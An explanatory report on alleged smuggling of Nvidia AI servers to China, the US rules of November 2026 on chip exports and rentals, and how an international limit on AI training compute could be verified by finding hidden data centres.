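In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

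In the official account, $2.5 billion is the value of the servers purchased, though news reports often give it as the value of those smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the purchased servers went to China, but they give a value, at least $510 million, only for those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff had become suspicious as the orders grew. They held up shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space.

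The audit in August 2025 failed. The auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, and Sun sent photographs and videos of the servers instead, according to TechRadar. The real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, later warned Super Micro that the buyer was diverting its orders. The public accounts do not explain how the agency knew. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. After the inspection, the agency put the buyer's shipments on hold, so the dummies apparently did not work a second time.

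A dummy server cannot pass a test that requires it to run. If nine in ten servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who switched on two at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but no court has ruled on how many servers reached China.

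### Could the Thai buyer have used the servers?

Prosecutors have not named the buyer. Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The sources also said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies business ties with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

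If OBON was the buyer, an analyst could have tested its story by comparing the electricity its servers needed with the electricity available. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Each server cost about $300,000, the average price in the Sharetronic invoices.
- Each server held eight chips.
- Each chip needed 1,470 watts, including its share of the server, as at CoreWeave.
- OBON kept all the servers and ran them at the same time.

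At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips, which need 98 megawatts. The price is the least certain of these assumptions. The servers in a Taiwanese smuggling case cost about $540,000 each, based on the total value GZERO Media gives, but they had newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which implies a price of $250,000 per server.

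| Price per server | Servers | Chips | Power needed | Share of 300 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $540,000 | 4,600 | 37,000 | 54 megawatts | 18% |
| $300,000 | 8,300 | 67,000 | 98 megawatts | 33% |
| $250,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 118 megawatts | 39% |

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* puts the space OBON would have needed at 100 megawatts, and reports that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. If the national total is 300 megawatts, the start-up would have needed between a fifth and two-fifths of it. Cooling would have raised the requirement further.

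The pace of the orders was just as hard to explain. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. Those servers were sold within about three weeks and would have needed about 20 megawatts of power. Few companies could bring that much capacity online so quickly.

Nvidia rejects this reasoning. Its spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company added that start-ups can use servers to raise money for other needs, including data-centre space.

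The missing capacity did not prove that OBON was smuggling, because a company may buy servers before it has anywhere to run them. But if OBON had done this, the unused servers should have been in storage, where an inspector could have switched some on. The calculation was a good reason to send an inspector early. It also needed better evidence than leases, which the defendants allegedly forged. An electricity company's records would have been harder to fake, because the electricity company would have had to build the connection.

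In a separate case, a much simpler check raised suspicions about a supposed Thai customer. According to the US Department of Justice, the server seller noticed in January 2024 that an email about a compliance review included someone from a Chinese company but nobody from the Thai one, and called this "odd". The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand.

### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

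Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it diverted chips to Chinese companies. They opened their investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments that Outlook India reported. A mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the data centres it had disclosed caught officials' attention, according to Tom's Hardware.

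Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, but it barred her from returning, according to The Korea Times.

The best-known evidence is that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own inspections found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's servers. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes both figures from press reports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites other reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies, but that figure doesn't show how many chips were delivered.

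The gap of 50,000 is 37 per cent of the imports, but it could have an innocent explanation:

- **Timing.** Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's inspections.
- **Location.** Others may have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.
- **Resale.** Megaspeed may have sold some chips lawfully to another company in the region.
- **Units.** Nvidia counted servers and racks and converted them into chips, while trade records may describe the same equipment differently.

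Nvidia could test these explanations by comparing the serial numbers it shipped with those its inspectors saw. Outsiders have only the totals, but they can ask where the chips might be running. At 1,470 watts each, 50,000 chips would need about 74 megawatts, so if they are in use in Malaysia or Thailand, Megaspeed should be able to say which buildings they are in.

Thairath reports that Nvidia says its inspections accounted for all the chips and found no evidence of diversion, and that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers either. But if Nvidia didn't have a full list of Megaspeed's imports, its inspectors could have found every chip they expected and still missed thousands. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

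Nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to obtain American exports. The listing is weak evidence that investigators had discovered anything new, because it came about two weeks after news reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, and after the treasury secretary publicly complained that Megaspeed was not on the list.

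The listing's practical effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that it hardly affects chips made in Taiwan, because the department left out a designation that would have extended the ban to foreign-made goods. But a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

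### Servers sent through Indonesia and Japan

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Super Micro's, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A reseller had ordered 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. False end-user documents stated that the servers would stay in a rented data centre in Taiwan.

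Early reports focused on Japan, a close American ally with many data centres. Jacobs, in *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring*, described at least one shipment that went to Japan and then to Hong Kong. But according to prosecutors' later account, in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), far more servers reached China through Indonesia.

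| Servers | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Indonesia | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 16 | Not specified, probably direct | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 8 | Japan, then Hong Kong | Reached Chinese buyers |
| 56 | A company in Japan | Taiwanese customs stopped them |

Nvidia and Super Micro had a rule that should have prevented the sale. For any order of more than eight servers, their staff had to visit the site and confirm how the customer would use the equipment. The data centre did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. The defendants allegedly hid this, and the Nvidia employee told the company that the verification was complete.

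An analyst looking at national figures would have seen nothing wrong, because 130 servers with eight chips each need about 1.5 megawatts, which is trivial for a country with as much electronics industry as Taiwan. The power shortage was visible only at the building, and the companies had left that inspection to people who could profit from the sale. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople often carry out these inspections. An inspector who earned nothing from the order would have had less reason to overlook the missing power supply.

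Customs officers reported irregularities in the last shipment, but 74 of the 130 servers had already left. Prosecutors charged eight defendants with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth in a related case about company funds. No court has yet tested the evidence. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities, according to PBS. The accused allegedly moved the servers with forklifts and shipping containers, although Jensen Huang had earlier insisted that such servers were too big to smuggle.

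### What Singapore and Malaysia do themselves

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers or customs officers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. It is also investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its purchases and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country.

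Customs data would give Singapore little help with the Megaspeed case. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Megaspeed's chips "did not even enter Singapore" and were routed through it to other countries. A company can buy chips in one country and have them clear customs in another, so an analyst who looked only at Singapore's imports would miss Megaspeed's.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to have a permit and tell the government at least 30 days in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires 30 days' notice for transfers of the most dangerous chemicals, but from both the sending and receiving countries. Under Malaysia's rule, only the exporter gives notice, and a smuggler who labels the boxes as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit.

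### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that left lawful buyers and the other on sales inside China.

The first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists have described as diverted or missing. They come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for allegations that are false or exaggerated, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

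**smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

A simplified version shows how much depends on the last term. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the total would be 191,000. Subtracting a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
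|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1.53 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a middle value of about 530,000 and a similar range. Epoch AI chose 25 per cent as its central detection rate partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. That is a reasonable starting point, but chip smuggling could be much easier or harder to detect. The result also depends heavily on whether Megaspeed diverted chips, which is unproven. If it diverted none, the middle estimate in the table would fall from 612,000 to 434,000.

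The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer, drawn from journalists' reports and an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Over both years, its version of this method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

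Other researchers have reached similar results.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Much of the difference between the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates comes from the mix of chip models rather than the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest.

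The trade would look far smaller from shipping records alone. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value, about $13.4 million, is about half a per cent of the purchases in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and a smuggler who repacks servers in unmarked boxes is unlikely to name them.

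The evidence is good enough to conclude that chips were smuggled on a large scale. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. But the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether smuggling had risen or fallen by half.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

If a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet, it does not need to smuggle one. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate.

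Flow tracking cannot detect this trade, because the chips stay in Malaysia while their computing power goes to China. Nvidia's sales records would match Malaysia's imports, an inspector would find every chip in its rack, and a location check would confirm that each one was in Malaysia.

The rentals may grow. A large Chinese technology company is expected to use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers at A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027, according to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times report.

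### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now restricts the use of AI chips as well as their sale. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries and access through intermediaries (National Law Review, 2026).

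The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight chips each.

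The rule adds linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between buildings that work as one system. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, and none of them would exceed the limit. Training one large model on chips scattered across these sites would be difficult. Running finished models would be much easier, because each site could run its own copies.

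The rule also covers data centres that start renting to Chinese companies after the sale. They need permission if they go over the limit, and those already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the US government presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This gives the enforcer an unusual advantage, because a data centre that doesn't answer can lose the chips, whereas companies in most embargo investigations gain by not answering.

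The checks still depend on what customers tell the data centre. A Chinese company could rent computing through a front company in Singapore, which would be the equivalent of a false end user, and customs officers would have no shipment to inspect. Investigators would have to trace payments, ownership records and login accounts instead. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products or videos, but an inspector could not tell by looking at the chips whether they were recommending videos or training a language model.

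The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if they report their shipments monthly. The reports must give the product, quantity, date, destination and any further end users, so they would supply part of the information in a chip registry. But they need not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not tell whether a particular server was the one in the report.

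Smugglers may respond by changing routes, as the dealers who supplied Russia did. The new country licences do not cover Japan, where eight of the Taiwanese servers went, or India, which appears in the C4ADS shipping records. Nvidia has gone further than the rule in the countries closest to the known cases, telling its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media.

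## Finding undeclared data centres, and whether a chip agreement could be verified

A registry, a timing test and a customs check all rely on chips having been recorded. A government that wanted to exceed a limit would use unrecorded chips, such as those it bought before the registry began, smuggled in or made in an undeclared factory. Iraq similarly kept its secret uranium machines out of the nuclear accounts. But unrecorded chips still need a building, electricity and cooling, which inspectors can search for.

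### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI looks for large data centres in satellite images, news reports and documents such as building permits. An AI data centre is recognisable from above by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A series of images also shows when workers clear the land, put on the roofs and finish each building.

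The equipment can even indicate how many chips are inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska supplies its computers with 237 megawatts (MW) and holds the equivalent of about 199,000 H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images, the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and the types of chip available.

Such searches still miss most of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding about 15 per cent of them, though it had looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI as saying that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power.

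An intelligence agency can search harder, but every sign of a data centre gets weaker as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at sites of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
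| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But the United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so that is still more than 170,000 buildings. Analysts would have to rule most of them out by the type of tower, since ordinary buildings often have smaller ones on the roof. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

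Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws almost as much power at night as during the day, unlike an office. An electricity company would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power-based methods mistake other work for AI training. A site powered by its own generators will not appear in the electricity company's records.

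Any of the builders, electricians, guards and engineers who work on a large data centre might also reveal it. A small one employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits and invoices. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but whoever places them must already know roughly where the site is.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. That threshold rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

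These results show that very small sites are hard to recognise. The smallest site the program can recognise may be under 10 MW, because the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW may also overstate how well the program finds large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites in that group. If there were 30, a program that misses nearly one in ten such sites would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The test also had to use data centres that researchers already knew about, which may be easier to recognise than one that a government has disguised.

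False alarms would also add to inspectors' work. If the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 170,000 smaller American buildings with cooling towers, they would have 1,700 extra sites to check. Finding a data centre in a whole country is much harder than recognising one in a picture, which may be why Epoch AI worries about overlooking sites ten times larger than Clymer's limit.

The computing power that fits under the limit is also growing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,400 at the site's present efficiency.

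### Hiding a data centre on purpose

A government could hide its chips in a working smelter, where the power use and cooling equipment would not look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say the range is very uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know what intelligence agencies can detect.

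Combining methods improves the odds of finding an undeclared data centre. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and informants each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a site. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. But one precaution can defeat two methods. An underground site with its own power plant could escape both the satellites and the electricity records, leaving only the informants' 40 per cent chance.

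A government could also divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each would be harder to find than one large site, but if each had a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one might also lead them to the others, through a shared supplier or engineer.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Most proposals would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train one AI model. The strictest of those Koopmanschap and Barten compare is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a million billion billion. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷,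 a thousand times higher.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion of these calculations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the time a hidden site needs is:

**time in seconds = calculations ÷ (chips × 989 trillion × 0.4)**

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
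| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |

A government would need nearly 100,000 chips to break the higher limit within a year, and a site that large is hard to hide. It could break the lower limit in a month with 1,000 chips, which would use about 1 MW and fit in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to track almost every chip before it disappeared, because searching for buildings would not work.

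### The proposals

Researchers have published several plans for verifying a chip agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines which parts of nuclear verification could work for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred measures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford, covers similar topics.

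| Proposal | What inspectors would count | Access they would need | What must be built first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Training on very large numbers of AI chips | Visits to check monitoring features in the chips | Secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing data |
| Baker and colleagues | All use of thousands of chips over several months | Chips, networks, power meters and staff | Monitoring devices and trusted computers to analyse the results |
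| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, factory output and training runs | Data centres and chip factories | Nothing for basic inspections, but tamper-resistant chips for remote checks |
| Harack and colleagues | Chips, factory output and training runs | Data centres, chip factories, airspace and power records | Monitoring devices and mathematical proofs of what a chip computed |
| Scher and colleagues | Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and training above 10²² calculations | At first, continuous physical access to chips | A joint inspection body, then chips that can report their own use |

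Inspectors could start without new hardware, but monitoring features built into chips would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that, if work began now, it would take until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 for enough chips to have them. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 hardware measures and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected the few known serious attempts to cheat. However, intelligence agencies did some of the detecting, and other violations may never have been discovered. Baker's more useful point is that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, so governments could start with a limited system for AI and give it the authority to expand. To prepare, they would develop ways to inspect chips that preserve privacy and set up that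 first system before a crisis.

**Six ways to check computing.** Baker and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that declared computing follows the rules and that no undeclared computing takes place. Their six methods are largely independent, so one could catch what another missed:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
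- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Inspectors could use the sensor readings for a calculation much like a nuclear material balance. Suppose power readings show that 10,000 H100s ran at normal load for 30 days. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they performed about 10.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the company declares jobs totalling 9.3 × 10²⁴, then 10²⁴ calculations are unaccounted for, enough for a training run at the draft treaty's limit. But a 10 per cent error in the estimate could explain the whole gap, so inspectors would also repeat parts of the declared jobs to check whether the results matched.

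Governments could set up the whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Some of the devices could be added to existing chips, so they might be ready before chips with built-in monitoring.

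Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty that would require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored data centre. Developers would need approval for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and larger runs would be banned. This limit would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about four times as many calculations as the treaty would allow.

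Inspectors do not need new technology to confirm that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest shutting down any chips whose use inspectors cannot check. A strict agreement could therefore start before better monitoring is available, but owners would lose the use of those chips until then.

**A halt to making training chips.** In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Inspectors could check the chip design at a few factories instead of watching every job in every data centre. Manufacturers would first have to make enough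 inference-only chips to replace the old ones, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could adapt the new chips for training.

### Objections to a verifiable agreement

**Inspectors could learn secrets.** An inspector who can tell whether a company is breaking the rules may also learn how it trains its models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could have distinguished a bomb test from an earthquake, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

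Baker replies that governments have accepted similar risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, and nearly all countries disclose their civilian nuclear sites. These precedents are a good answer to concerns about location, but an AI model is easier to steal than a missile because a device connected to the network could copy it. Baker and colleagues would let both sides examine the devices before use and would limit what the devices could report. This depends on equipment that nobody has yet built and tested against a determined state.

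Daley also argues that solving one problem can make another worse. If analysts get better at detecting violations from power readings, they can also learn more about a company's methods from the same readings, so the company may want to share less.

**Chips are small and easy to move.** An inspector at Votkinsk could not miss a missile leaving the factory, but a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the Mint article on the hardwired pause, accepts that nobody may be able to detect someone training a small model on one computer, but replies that a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips and months or years. This reply is strong if the agreement covers only the largest models, but it does not help with a limit of 10²⁴ calculations.

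Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, 16 H100s could reach in 68 days a level that would have taken them five years at the start. If the trend continued for ten years, a job that now needs 300,000 chips would need about five.

The most serious technical objection to a long agreement is that better training methods reduce the number of chips needed, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into such methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But researchers can work out better methods on paper, which leaves inspectors nothing physical to count. Progress might slow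 during a pause because researchers need chips to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much.

**Millions of chips are already in use.** New chips will soon outnumber old ones if production continues, so some plans would monitor only the new ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not what share of the total they make up. They would use company records, power data, intelligence and short-notice inspections to find the old chips.

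The hardwired pause would phase out the old chips as inference-only ones became available, but a government could hide some of the old ones. At the 5 per cent yearly failure rate used in the registry example, 60 per cent of a hidden stock would still work after ten years. Old chips would remain a problem for most of the pause, and each would become more useful as training requirements fell.

**Each country would check itself.** Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

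Company reports are not enough for this purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to developing more capable models. They think strict auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6 per cent error would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough to break the draft treaty's limit in a day.

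Foreign inspectors would provide a better check, but only if the inspected government could not turn them away. Under the draft treaty, a council made up at first of the United States and China would approve short-notice inspections, and its decisions would need both members' consent. As written, this appears to let either country veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no such veto. The draft treaty also allows both countries to use satellites and other intelligence, which neither can veto.

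Within a few years, inspectors could probably verify an agreement that limited only the very largest training runs, if they could enter data centres and chip factories in both countries. They could not verify a limit near 10²⁴ calculations with confidence today, because too many old chips are missing from the records and a small hidden site would be enough to exceed it.

### What governments agreed in 2026

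By early December 2026, no government had publicly committed to an international limit on AI hardware or to foreign inspections of its AI chips. The United States and China had held talks on AI, but neither had announced a plan to negotiate such a limit.

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards earlier in the year but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

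Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, officials planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel. American officials said that export controls were not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Export controls are also unilateral, so the United States makes no promise in return that China could verify.

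After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Counting chips would not verify it, because a chip that recommends a target looks the same whether or not a person approves the strike.

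China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control, while his ministries opposed the new American rule on renting chips, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

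Some American analysts do not want the talks to go further. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports dialogue and voluntary norms but warns against binding commitments and "verifiable metrics". Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to approve it. Shapira predicts in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the two presidents will make an emergency deal after an AI disaster, but says the technology to verify one does not yet exist.

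The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years and produce a set of smaller arrangements instead of a single arms control treaty. It also says China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, so American officials may not know whom to negotiate with.
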